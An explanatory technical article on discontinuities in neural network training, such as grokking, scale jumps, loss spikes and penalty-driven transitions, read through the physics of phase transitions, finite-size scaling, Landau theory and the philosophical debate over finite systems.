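# Kinds of discontinuity in neural network learning

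## Four kinds of jump and the physics vocabulary used for them

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale properties of a material as an outside condition, such as temperature or pressure, passes a particular value. Examples include water boiling into steam and iron losing its magnetism in a furnace. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of the idea in machine learning to 1988 work on how many patterns a perceptron, a very simple artificial neural network, can store. Researchers now apply the term to almost any sudden change in a network, such as an ability that appears partway through training, an ability that large models have and small ones lack, or a setting beyond which training fails. These changes differ in their causes and in what the researcher varies, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

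### How a network learns

A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a prediction. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called weights. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network with about 400,000 weights on small arithmetic puzzles. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

The loss measures how far a network's predictions are from the correct answers, and training is the process of lowering it. At each gradient step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network and calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the learning rate as the multiplier on these adjustments, so a larger learning rate changes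 the weights more at each step. The glossary also warns that the loss can stay almost constant for many steps before falling again, so a flat stretch may falsely suggest that learning has finished.

A training run is the sequence of steps from the starting weights to the final ones. The starting weights are random, and the order of the examples usually is too. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed are two samples of the same procedure. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, batch size or number of layers, that the researcher chooses and the gradient steps do not adjust. For most of their experiments, Power and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of at most 512 examples, and they repeated each experiment with three seeds or, in one case, seven.

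Model scale usually means the number of weights, though some authors use it for the amount of computation used in training. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the network learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. Later stages turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

Researchers test a network on examples kept out of training. Its accuracy on these unseen examples is the share it answers correctly, and a network that does well on them generalizes. Accuracy is coarser than loss, because a wrong answer can get much closer to being right, which lowers the loss, without changing the accuracy.

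### Four curves that look alike

Most claims of a phase transition in a neural network rest on one of four kinds of plot. Each has a nearly flat stretch and a steep one, so they are easy to confuse at a glance.

| Plot | Horizontal axis | Where the points come from |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy during training | Training step | One run, measured again and again |
| Benchmark score by model size | Number of weights, or training computation | Many runs, at least one for each model |
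| Final loss by setting | A hyperparameter, or the quantity of training data | Many runs, at least one for each setting |
| Training loss with a spike | Training step | One run |

The best-known accuracy curve comes from Power and colleagues. They trained a network on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap round to zero after 96, and tested it on the other half. The network answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. On the unseen problems it made hardly any progress for 100,000 steps, and it approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late generalization grokking. How sudden it looks depends partly on the scale used for the step count. The rise looks abrupt on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale it may take up as much as nine tenths of the run. *Not All Explanations for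 Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that grokking typically occurs on small algorithmic datasets, so the curve is a poor guide to what large models usually do.

A plot of benchmark scores (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions) against model size can have the same shape, but each point is a separate model with its own random start, and the line between two points covers sizes that nobody trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, groups the two curves together, stating that small increases "in scale or training time" produce qualitative changes in behaviour. The review concludes that tests on intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, offer limited assurance about the finished model. A small model is not an early checkpoint of a large one, so this conclusion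 follows from jumps during training, not from jumps with scale. Jumps with scale are instead a reason for caution when inferring a large model's abilities from those of a small one.

Lavie and colleagues give a clear example of a jump in final loss as the amount of training data increases. They trained networks to copy, at each position in a sequence, the symbol one place earlier. Each network had a single layer of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the output at another. With standard attention, the loss dropped sharply once the training set reached about 300 sequences. They trained a separate group of networks at each quantity of data, so the drop is a difference between finished networks, not a change observed in one network during training. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) applies the same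 method to two hyperparameters at once. It maps the final test loss over a plane and marks boundaries between regions, one of which combines a high loss with a persistent memory of the starting weights.

Some steep curves of this sort have no jump. Power and colleagues also measured how many steps a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems as they reduced the training data, and the number grew fast but without a break. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of all the problems in the training set, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median number of steps by 40 to 50%.

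A loss spike, like grokking, happens within a single run and is plotted against training steps. After falling for thousands of steps, the loss rises sharply within a few. It may then come back down, or the run may diverge, meaning that the loss grows without limit or stays too high for the run to be useful. A spike undoes earlier learning, whereas in grokking the network gains an ability and usually keeps it.

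The source of the points also affects how to average them. If grokking happens at step 200,000 under one seed and at step 600,000 under another, the average of the two curves is a staircase, and the average of a hundred such curves is a gentle slope that no single run followed. In a plot of final losses, an average can hide that every run ended with either a very low loss or a very high one.

### Phases and transitions in water and iron

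The control parameter is the quantity that the experimenter changes, such as the temperature of a pot of water on a stove. The order parameter is a measured quantity whose value indicates which phase the system is in, such as density for boiling water. A phase is harder to define. Schwartz (2019), in *Lecture 9*, settles on a state of matter whose properties vary smoothly as conditions change, so the definition depends on where they stop doing so. In the strict sense, a phase transition is a value of the control parameter at which an average over a very large system, or the slope of that average, stops being smooth.

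At ordinary pressure, water is a liquid at 99.9 °C and a gas less than a thousandth as dense at 100.1 °C. Physicists call a transition with such a jump in density first-order. Boiling also absorbs heat without raising the temperature. By Schwartz's figures, turning water into steam takes about six times as much energy as warming it from its freezing point to its boiling point.

The atoms in iron act as tiny magnets, called spins, and in a permanent magnet they point the same way. The order parameter is the magnetisation, the average direction of the spins. As the iron warms, the magnetisation shrinks, reaches zero at 1043 K (770 °C) and stays at zero above that. Its graph has a sharp corner at this critical temperature but no jump, so the transition is called continuous, or second-order.

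### The free energy as a landscape

Both transitions come from competition between energy and entropy. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so energy favours order. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. Among 100 spins, one arrangement has every spin pointing up, while about 10²⁹ arrangements have half up and half down. Heat keeps shuffling the spins. Each disordered arrangement is less probable than the ordered one, but there are so many disordered arrangements that at high temperature the magnet is almost always in one of them.

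The free energy combines the two effects in one number, F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. Because temperature multiplies entropy, heating gives more weight to the number of arrangements. For a rough estimate of the temperature at which the aligned and random states have equal free energy, suppose that full alignment gives each of N spins an energy of −ε. The aligned state then has free energy −Nε, since a single arrangement has zero entropy. In the random state the energies roughly cancel, but the 2ᴺ arrangements contribute an entropy of Nk ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, so the free energy is −NkT ln 2. The two are equal when kT = ε/ln 2, which is also Schwartz's estimate of the critical temperature. This estimate compares only the two extremes. Real iron can pass through every degree of partial alignment,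 so its magnetisation fades gradually rather than jumping.

In *Statistical Field Theory*, Tong (2017) draws the free energy as a curve over all possible values of the magnetisation. Each point on the horizontal axis represents every arrangement of spins with that average, and the lowest point of the curve gives the measured magnetisation. The lowest point dominates because the number of spins multiplies every difference in height. If one minimum is lower than another by only 10⁻²⁰ of the thermal energy kT per spin, then in a magnet of 10²³ spins it is more probable by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. The change from one minimum to the other is perfectly sharp only with an infinite number of spins, but in a piece of iron no instrument could detect the rounding.

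Above the critical temperature, the curve has one valley, at zero magnetisation. Below that temperature, it has two equally deep valleys, one for "up" and one for "down". The transition is continuous because the two valleys start together at zero and move apart gradually as the iron cools.

Below its critical temperature, the same piece of iron can also undergo a first-order transition when an applied magnetic field gradually changes from pointing down to pointing up. The field tilts the landscape, so when it changes sign, the "up" valley becomes deeper than the "down" valley and the equilibrium magnetisation jumps from down to up. But the "down" valley does not vanish at once, and the iron can remain there for a long time, in what physicists call a metastable state, until a fluctuation carries it over the ridge. The iron may lag again if the field swings back, and this dependence on the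 direction of change is called hysteresis.

In a steady magnetic field, heating the iron produces no transition, and the magnetisation declines smoothly at every temperature. A crossover is a change of regime that is rapid but stays smooth however large the system becomes. Water can also pass from liquid to gas without a transition. The boundary between the two ends at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, and water does not boil if its temperature and pressure follow a path around that end point.

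A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states. It doesn't require entropy or many particles, and can occur in a model with a single weight. If the loss is w²/2, its minimum is at w = 0 and its slope is w, so a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the weight by 1 − η. When η is below 1, the weight shrinks steadily towards zero. Between 1 and 2, it still shrinks but changes sign at every step. Above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weight diverges, so the resting state at zero loses its stability at η = 2. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) reports the same two thresholds for training in a linear model, with oscillation at step sizes between 1 and 2 and divergence above 2.

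### From magnets to networks

Like a free energy, a network's loss can be pictured as a landscape with valleys, but it gives a value for each setting of the weights and doesn't count arrangements. Lavie and colleagues construct a closer counterpart. They start from a probability distribution over weights, given the training data, and add up the probabilities of all the weight settings that produce the same attention pattern. The negative logarithm of this total is a landscape over patterns, and it includes an entropy because many settings can give the same pattern. Its control parameter is the number of training sequences, and its order parameter is the strength of the copying pattern. Training does not move straight down this landscape, because gradient steps act on the weights rather than on the pattern.

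Other uses of the vocabulary are looser. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Bahri and colleagues, who reviewed a decade of statistical physics applied to deep learning, caution that training takes place far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor for a change of regime. This caution applies most strongly to curves with training time on the horizontal axis, because a free energy describes where a system settles under fixed conditions, and a network has not settled while it is still training.

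Four questions bring out how far a given case resembles water or iron.

Grokking and loss spikes can occur during training while the experimenter holds the settings fixed. Training time is then the horizontal axis of the plot but not a control parameter.

**What jumps?** It may be the loss, the accuracy or some quantity inside the network, and one can jump while another moves smoothly.

**Which quantity becomes large?** For water, the quantity that becomes large is the number of molecules. Lavie and colleagues let the width of the network and the length of the sequences grow, and *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* suggests that wider networks may show more pronounced boundaries than the fairly small one it studies. In plots of benchmark score against model size, size is already the control parameter, so some other quantity has to grow large.

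**Does reversing the change undo the jump?** It does for steam, which condenses when it cools. Separate training runs can't show whether it does for a network, because each starts from new random weights rather than those reached at the previous setting. A test for hysteresis has to continue from the weights already reached, for instance by raising the learning rate in stages and then lowering it again within one run. After a loss spike, engineers can reload a checkpoint from before the trouble began, but that replaces the network's state, so it doesn't show whether a lower learning rate alone would have brought it back.

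## Whether a finite network trained for a finite time can have a true phase transition

A finite network trained for a finite time usually cannot have a phase transition in the strict sense, because averages in a finite system with some randomness are smooth everywhere. These averages can still change extremely steeply, and physicists can calculate how steeply for a system of a given size. A few kinds of jump are exceptions and can occur even in small systems.

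### Why finite averages are smooth

In a magnet at temperature T, the probability of an arrangement of spins with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). The sum of these terms over all possible arrangements is the partition function, Z, and the free energy is −kT times the logarithm of Z. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, set out the standard argument that a finite magnet can't have a true phase transition. Each term varies smoothly with temperature and with the applied magnetic field, and there are finitely many terms, so Z is smooth. Every term is also positive, so Z is never zero and its logarithm is smooth too. The magnetisation is a slope of the free energy, so it can't have a jump or a corner. The argument doesn't hold for an infinite magnet, because the sum then has infinitely many terms.

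Similar reasoning applies to a training run. If the loss and the network's formula are both smooth, the weights after one gradient step vary smoothly with the learning rate. Repeating the step 10,000 times preserves this smoothness, so for a given seed the final weights are a smooth function of the learning rate, though it may be a very steep one. Under mild conditions, the same is true of any average over seeds. Many networks contain functions with a corner, which can put corners into the result of a single run, but averaging over random starting weights usually smooths them out.

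The question does not arise at finite size for control parameters that take only discrete values. A training set can contain 300 or 301 sequences but no number in between, so a plot of loss against the number of sequences is a set of separate points, which cannot be classed as smooth or broken. The amount of data becomes a continuous parameter only in a limit, for instance as the ratio of samples to input dimensions when both go to infinity.

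### How the rounding shrinks with size

Consider a system of N parts with two phases, A and B, each a valley in the free-energy landscape. Let x be the amount by which B's free energy per part is lower than A's, in units of kT. The odds in favour of B are exp(Nx), so the probability of finding the system in B is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−Nx)).

This probability rises from 10% at Nx = −2.197 to 90% at Nx = 2.197, so the change from mostly A to mostly B happens over a range of x that is 4.39/N wide. For N = 100, the range is 0.0439 wide, and an experimenter who changes x in steps of 0.001 would see a gradual change. For N = 1,000,000, it is 0.00000439 wide, and the same experimenter would see a jump, although the curve is smooth in both cases.

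Butterfield and Bouatta calculate the average value of a single spin, the smallest possible magnet. In a field of strength H (again in units of kT), it is tanh H, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If N spins could only flip together, their average would be tanh(NH), which is the two-valley curve again on a different vertical scale. Real spins can flip separately, but below the critical temperature they tend to align, and as the magnet grows, most of the change in magnetisation happens in a narrower interval around zero field.

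In 1952 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee showed where the singularity comes from by letting the control parameter take complex values. The partition function is never zero at real values, but it can be zero at complex ones, where its logarithm, and so the free energy, is singular. In the two-valley example Z is proportional to 1 + exp(−Nx), which is zero when Nx equals ±iπ, ±3iπ, ±5iπ and so on. These zeros lie on a vertical line through x = 0, and the nearest are π/N from the real axis. That distance is 0.031 for N = 100 and 0.0000031 for N = 1,000,000. As N grows, the zeros get closer together and approach the real axis from both sides. In the limit they reach it at x = 0 and divide it into two parts. In a crossover the zeros stay some distance from the axis however large the system becomes.

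The rounding of a continuous transition usually shrinks more slowly. Near the critical temperature of a magnet, fluctuations in one spin affect others up to a typical distance called the correlation length. If t is the fractional distance from the critical temperature, the correlation length grows as |t|^(−ν), where ν is a constant that depends on the type of magnet. It becomes infinite at t = 0 in an infinite magnet, but in a magnet L spins across it can't grow much beyond L. Rounding therefore sets in where |t|^(−ν) is about L, which means at a distance of about L^(−1/ν) from the critical temperature. The finite-size scaling formula for the magnetisation m puts this into one line:

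m = L^(−β/ν) f(t L^(1/ν)).

Here β describes how the magnetisation of an infinite magnet vanishes, as |t|^β, and f is the same smooth curve for every size. To test the formula, researchers measure m in systems of several sizes and plot m L^(β/ν) against t L^(1/ν). If the formula holds, the curves coincide.

In the two-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of a magnet in which each spin on a flat grid points up or down, ν is 1 and β is 1/8. The width of the transition shrinks as 1/L, which is proportional to one over the square root of the number of spins. Going from 100 to 1,000,000 spins makes the transition 100 times narrower, compared with 10,000 times in the two-valley example. The width of a crossover stops shrinking at some size, so a steep curve measured at only one size could be either a crossover or a rounded transition.

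### Jumps that need no large system

The smoothness argument assumes some noise, such as a temperature above zero. In the two-valley formula, x is a difference in free energy divided by kT, so lowering the temperature sharpens the curve just as raising N does. At zero temperature the system is always in the lower valley. If the valleys have heights h and −h, the lowest point jumps from one to the other as h passes zero, even in a system with a single part. The global minimum of a small multilayer network's loss can jump in the same way. But gradient descent only moves downhill from its starting point and may never reach the global minimum, so such a jump need not show up in training.

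Bifurcations don't need a large system either, as the single weight that becomes unstable at a learning rate of 2 shows. But the boundary is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many steps. After 1,000 steps, the weight has shrunk to about 0.00004 of its starting value at a learning rate of 1.99 and has grown about 21,000-fold at 2.01, and its size varies smoothly between those two rates.

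Menon and Callender describe a further exception in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*. If a system's energy is fixed exactly, and not just on average by the temperature of its surroundings, its entropy can have non-smooth points at finite size. These occur where the set of arrangements open to the system changes topology, for example by splitting into separate pieces. Physicists can't simply identify these points with phase transitions, because the points form a continuous range in an infinite system.

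### The dispute over finite systems

The water in a kettle has finitely many molecules, and it boils. In 2001 the philosopher Craig Callender turned this into a paradox, which Mainwood (2006), in *Is More Different?*, presents as four statements:

1. Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions.
2. Real systems have finitely many parts.
3. A phase transition occurs when the partition function has a singularity.
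4. Real systems have phase transitions.

Because a finite system's partition function has no singularity of this kind, at least one of the statements must be false. Mainwood identifies someone who rejects each one. The chemist Ilya Prigogine rejected the first, holding that new laws appear in large systems. Others question the second, arguing that no system is completely cut off from the rest of the universe. Mainwood replies with the example of two kettles side by side, only one of which is boiling. Both are coupled to the same universe, so the coupling can't explain the difference. The physicist Leo Kadanoff rejected the fourth, writing in a textbook that no phase transitions occur in systems with finitely many degrees of freedom. Mainwood thinks this only rewords the problem, since we still need to explain why a theory of infinite systems predicts so well what happens in a kettle.

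Callender himself rejects the third. In his view, smooth partition functions govern real boiling and "in some sense approximate a singularity". Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, finds this inadequate. He regards the difference between liquid and gas as a physical discontinuity, like the breaking of a drop from a stream of water, and argues that physicists need the infinite idealisation to understand it even though every real system is finite. But boiling takes time, as Mainwood points out, and while it lasts part of the water is liquid and part is gas, so the density of the whole sample need not jump. Menon and Callender describe the reverse process, condensation. Small droplets form by chance in the vapour and most shrink away, but one that exceeds a critical radius keeps growing until liquid has replaced the vapour. Simulations of finite Ising magnets show the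 same process when the field reverses, with no infinite limit.

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield explains why the singularity seems to appear suddenly in an infinite system. In Menon and Callender's version of his example, a function equals −1 up to −1/N, rises in a straight line to 1 at 1/N, and stays there. The function has no jump for any finite N, however large, but its graph gets steadily closer to one as N grows. The change seems sudden because we ask a yes-or-no question about something that changes by degrees. Butterfield and Bouatta conclude that the steep rise at finite N is the physically real behaviour. This answers Batterman convincingly for a single magnet or kettle. Batterman's case is stronger on why quite different materials have the same critical exponents, since the usual explanation relies on infinite systems.

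The philosopher John Norton distinguishes two things physicists do when they take a limit. They may use the limiting value as an approximate description of the finite system, or they may replace the finite system with an infinite one. The approximation can work even when no suitable infinite system exists. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume tends to zero as the sphere grows, but no infinite sphere has a ratio of zero, because a sphere that filled all of space would have no surface. A limiting curve can therefore be accurate for a large network even if nobody can say what an infinite network would be.

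Some steep curves never become jumps as the system grows, so a steep curve alone doesn't establish a phase transition. Mainwood therefore proposes that a finite system has a phase transition if and only if the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. By this definition, even four spins in a square could have a phase transition, because the infinite two-dimensional Ising model has a singularity. Mainwood is willing to accept that, but he suggests also requiring that the system be large or the curve steep. In *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) make the idea more quantitative. They call the steep features of a large finite system incipient singularities, and judge them by checking whether the properties of increasingly large systems converge on those of the infinite one. Researchers can do the same with neural networks by training several sizes and applying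 finite-size scaling.

Patricia Palacios, another philosopher of physics, compares the limit of infinite size with the limit of infinite time. She finds the first easier to justify, because real materials are already large enough to show the limiting behaviour. Physicists also use infinite-time limits to explain why systems reach equilibrium, but there the limiting behaviour may take far longer to appear than anyone could realistically wait. One therefore needs to know how fast a quantity converges as well as whether it does. Similarly, a theorem about a network trained for infinitely many steps may be a poor guide to a run that stops after 100,000.

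### Which limit applies to a network

A network has several numbers that could grow: its width (the number of artificial neurons in a layer), the input dimension (how many numbers make up each input), the number of samples and the number of training steps. Water has only its number of molecules. Mainwood's definition therefore applies to a network only after someone has chosen which of these numbers grow and which ratios stay fixed.

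Whether there is a phase transition can depend on the choice of series. For example, a network might have 1,000 input dimensions and 10,000 samples, on a task that requires 20 samples per dimension to learn. If the number of samples grows in proportion to the dimension, the ratio stays at 10 and no network in the series learns the task. If it grows as the square of the dimension, the ratio reaches 20 at dimension 2,000 and every larger network learns the task. The original network belongs to both series. A strict phase transition is therefore a property of a series of networks, and a claim to have found one should specify the series.

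The order of the limits matters as well. A randomly chosen direction in d dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given direction, where 1 means perfect alignment. Suppose a network has to find a target direction, starting from a random one, and each training step multiplies its overlap by 1.1 until it reaches 1. This takes about 73 steps with d = 1,000,000 and about 145 with d = 10¹². If d goes to infinity first, the overlap after any fixed number of steps tends to zero and the network never learns, whereas if time goes to infinity first, the overlap reaches 1 for every d. When both are finite, the result depends on how the number of steps compares with the logarithm of d.

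### A threshold in samples per dimension

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, apply these ideas to a network small enough to analyse exactly. The number of samples n and the input dimension d go to infinity with their ratio, δ = n/d, fixed. The inputs are random, and the correct answer depends only on the input's components along a few hidden directions, which the network has to find. Gradient descent trains only the first of the network's two layers, using all the samples at every step. In the main example, the network is a single neuron, there is one hidden direction, and the correct answer is the square of the input's component along it.

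Squaring makes this direction hard to find. An input and its mirror image have the same answer, so the answers don't show which way along the hidden direction an input points, and the slope of the loss does not push the weights towards that direction. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the overlap between the weights and a hard direction tends to zero as d grows. The weights move during this stage, but in this example they only overfit to chance patterns in the training set.

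The next stage of training depends on the curvature of the loss, which is described by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and a negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in that direction. Most of the eigenvalues form a continuous band. When δ is above a threshold, a negative eigenvalue separates from the bottom of the band, and its direction has a definite overlap with the hidden one. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvalues has a direction that overlaps with the hidden one in the limit. So above the threshold, the first stage of training leaves the network near a saddle, where the loss is almost flat but decreases as the network moves towards the hidden direction.

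The proof covers the Hessian after any fixed number of steps, with n and d taken to infinity first. It extends to the limit of many steps if the limiting dynamics settle down. The link between this transition in the shape of the loss and what the network learns is heuristic. Because the overlap starts at around 1/√d, escaping from the saddle takes a number of steps proportional to log d, which a theorem about a fixed number of steps does not cover. Montanari and Wang support the link with simulations and list its proof as an open problem.

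For a neuron with the GeLU activation function, the calculated threshold rises from about 4.35 samples per dimension at the start of training to 5.85 after ten steps. Extrapolating from these values with a fitted curve gives a limit of about 6.0. The best algorithm for this problem needs only 0.5 samples per dimension, a twelfth as many, and researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can succeed with fewer in problems of this kind. Gradient descent needs more because it in effect searches for the hidden direction in a matrix that weights each sample, and these weights aren't tuned for the search. They depend on the activation function, the loss and the training settings. With a different activation function, the predicted threshold is 3.6. Starting the GeLU neuron from the best algorithm's output, instead of from a random initialization, cut the number of samples it needed by a factor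 of about five.

Montanari and Wang tested the prediction at d = 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, with 60 runs at each setting and at most 1,000 steps per run. They counted a run as a success if its final overlap was at least 0.5. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around δ = 6, close to the prediction. But these sizes are a limited test of the infinite limit. If the width of the rise shrinks as 1/√d, it only halves between the smallest dimension and the largest. The natural logarithm of d rises only from 6.9 to 8.3, so the two stages of training are not far apart. Montanari and Wang note that at such sizes a network may learn somewhat below the final threshold, because the threshold is lower early in training.

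The two stages also produce a form of grokking. In one run with d = 5,000 and δ = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. At around step 80, the neuron aligned with the hidden direction and the gap between the two losses closed. Both settled at about 0.6, so the neuron had found the direction but could not reproduce the answers exactly. In other runs, Montanari and Wang varied the amount of data. At δ = 5, below the threshold, the neuron never learned the direction. It took about 300 steps at δ = 10 and about 100 at δ = 15, and at δ = 50 it learned quickly with almost no gap between the losses. They attribute the longer delay near the threshold to the separate eigenvalue lying closer to the band, which gives its direction less of an advantage over the others. These delays are far shorter than those in Power and colleagues' division experiment,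 and the neuron overfits much less than their network did.

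## First-order transitions, continuous transitions and crossovers

In 1937 Lev Landau proposed writing the free energy near a transition as a short polynomial in the order parameter. The powers in the polynomial and the signs of their coefficients determine whether a transition occurs and whether it is continuous or first-order. The method also predicts the kind of transition and its position in some small neural networks.

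Let m be the order parameter and F(m) the free energy per part, in units of kT. The probability that a system of N parts has the value m is then proportional to exp(−N F(m)).

### A minimum that moves away from zero

A magnet in zero field behaves the same if every spin flips, so its free energy can contain only even powers of m. The simplest polynomial with a continuous transition is

F = r m²/2 + m⁴/4,

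where the control parameter r is positive above the critical temperature and negative below it. The slope of F is rm + m³. While r is positive, the slope is zero only at m = 0. When r is negative, m = 0 becomes the top of a hill, and the minima are at m = ±√(−r). They are at ±0.1 when r = −0.01 and at ±0.01 when r = −0.0001, so m leaves zero without a jump, though its graph is vertical at that point.

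This square root is a power law with exponent 1/2. Landau's method gives the same exponent for every system with a polynomial of this form. The two-dimensional Ising model has an exponent of 1/8, which differs from the 1/2 that Landau's method predicts because his polynomial leaves out fluctuations that vary from one part of the magnet to another.

Two further signatures can give warning of a continuous transition, because they begin before the order parameter leaves zero. Both come from the shape of the valley. Its curvature at m = 0 is r, so as r approaches zero the valley flattens and m fluctuates more widely. With 10,000 parts, the typical fluctuation is 0.01 at r = 1 and about 0.08 at r = 0, where only the m⁴ term holds m in place. The system also recovers more slowly from a disturbance, which physicists call critical slowing down. If m moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, a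 small displacement decays as e^(−rt), so the recovery time is 1/r. At r = 0 the displacement shrinks only as 1/√(2t), and each tenfold reduction takes 100 times as long as the one before.

### A minimum that another one overtakes

A negative m⁴ term, with an m⁶ term to keep F from falling for ever, produces a first-order transition:

F = r m²/2 − m⁴/4 + m⁶/6.

Above r = 0.25, the only valley is at zero. At r = 0.25 a second valley appears at m = 0.71, along with its mirror image at −0.71, but at first it is shallower than the one at zero. The valleys are equally deep at r = 0.1875, when the second has moved to m = 0.87. As r falls past this value, the lowest point jumps from 0 to 0.87. The valley at zero remains until r = 0, where it becomes a hill.

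The two valleys coexist between r = 0 and r = 0.25, which sets the extent of the hysteresis. Without enough noise to cross the ridge, a system stays at zero until r falls to 0, and as r increases again, it stays in the outer valley until r reaches 0.25. When the valleys are equally deep, the curvature at zero is still 0.1875, so the fluctuations and recovery time around m = 0 remain finite up to a jump at that point.

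At r = 0.1875, a histogram of the size of m, ignoring its sign, has two peaks. The ridge between the valleys is 1/96 higher than their floors, so in a system of N parts the lowest point between the peaks is e^(−N/96) times as high as the peaks. This is 35% of their height for 100 parts and 0.003% for 1,000. As the system grows, the peaks stay the same distance apart and a smaller share of values falls between them. Below a continuous transition, a histogram of m can also have two peaks, at ±√(−r), but these merge as r approaches zero.

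The names "first-order" and "second-order" refer to the lowest derivative, with respect to r, at which the minimum value of F jumps. In the first-order example, the first derivative jumps from 0.375 to 0 as r rises past 0.1875. In the continuous example, the first derivative is continuous, but the second jumps from −1/2 to 0.

### A change that stays smooth

A weak field turns the continuous transition into a crossover. With a field of 0.1, the polynomial becomes

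F = r m²/2 + m⁴/4 − 0.1m.

Its lowest point is at m = 0.10 when r = 1, at 0.46 when r = 0 and at 1.05 when r = −1. The order parameter rises quickly as r falls, but it is never exactly zero, so there is no value of r at which it leaves zero. The curvature at the lowest point falls to 0.51 and then rises again. Fluctuations and recovery times therefore peak, but the peak doesn't become sharper or relatively higher in a larger system.

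A weaker field gives a steeper crossover. With a field of 0.001, the smallest curvature is about 0.02, and in a small system the crossover would be hard to tell from a continuous transition. A steep curve or growing fluctuations measured at only one system size are therefore weak evidence of a continuous transition.

### A network with a penalty on its weights

Engineers often add an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to the loss to discourage large weights. The penalty competes with the fit to the data much as entropy competes with energy. The simplest example is a chain of L weights with no activation functions between them, whose output is the input times s, the product of the weights. Suppose the correct output is h times the input, with h = 0.8, and the inputs have an average square of 1. The average loss, with the usual factor of one half, is then (s − h)²/2.

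Let the penalty be b/2 times the sum of the squared weights. For a given product s, this sum is smallest when all the weights are equal, each being s^(1/L), and the penalty is then (bL/2)s^(2/L). The total to minimise is

V(s) = (s − h)²/2 + (bL/2)s^(2/L).

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) derives an equivalent function for linear networks with many weights in each layer. During training, the penalty shrinks differences between the layers exponentially, so the assumption of equal weights becomes accurate.

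With one weight (L = 1), the minimum is s = h/(1 + b). It shrinks as the penalty b grows but never reaches zero, so there is no transition.

**Two weights.** With L = 2, the penalty is bs and the slope of V is s − h + b. The minimum is at s = h − b until b reaches 0.8, and at zero for larger b, so the transition is continuous. Written in terms of a single weight w = √s, V is w⁴/2 − (h − b)w² plus a constant, which is Landau's first polynomial in other units. As b approaches 0.8, w falls to zero as √(0.8 − b) while s falls linearly, so the exponent depends on which is used as the order parameter. Ladewig and colleagues also solve the training dynamics exactly and find that the weight decays as 1/√t at the critical penalty, which is the critical slowing down that Landau's polynomial implies.

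**Three weights.** With L = 3, the slope of V is zero when

b = (h − s)s^(1/3).

The right-hand side rises from zero to a maximum of 0.351 at s = h/4 = 0.2, then falls back to zero at s = h. For any b between 0 and 0.351, two values of s therefore satisfy the equation. The larger is a valley and the smaller is a ridge that separates it from another valley at s = 0. The two valleys are equally deep when V(s) = V(0), or

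s²/2 − hs + (3b/2)s^(2/3) = 0.

Substituting the expression for b and dividing by s gives s = h/2 = 0.4, so b = 0.4 × 0.4^(1/3) = 0.295. As the penalty rises past this value, the lowest point of V jumps from s = 0.4 to s = 0.

The nonzero state remains a local minimum beyond the transition. At b = 0.32, it lies at s = 0.34 with V = 0.340, higher than the 0.320 at s = 0, but the ridge between them has a height of 0.348. A network that follows this state as the penalty rises reaches s = 0.2 at b = 0.351, where the valley merges with the ridge and disappears. This is a bifurcation, and it occurs at a higher penalty than the phase transition. Under gradient descent without noise, the network leaves the nonzero state only at the bifurcation, because the depth of a separate valley does not affect its path.

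Lowering the penalty again doesn't restore the network. Near zero, V is approximately h²/2 + (3b/2)w² − hw³. For any positive penalty b, the squared term outweighs the cubed one when w is small enough, so zero remains a local minimum. A network that has collapsed to zero stays there unless noise carries it over the barrier. Some researchers propose this kind of escape as an explanation of grokking.

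For two or more weights, the same calculation puts the nonzero minimum at s = h(L − 2)/(L − 1) when the depths are equal. Extra layers make the jump larger and the metastable range wider:

| Weights in the chain | Jump in s | Penalty at the transition | Penalty at which the nonzero state disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.295 | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.533 | 0.195 | 0.275 |
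| 10 | 0.711 | 0.068 | 0.194 |

These transitions are sharp even in so small a network because, without noise, the chain behaves like a system at zero temperature.

### The effect of depth in larger networks

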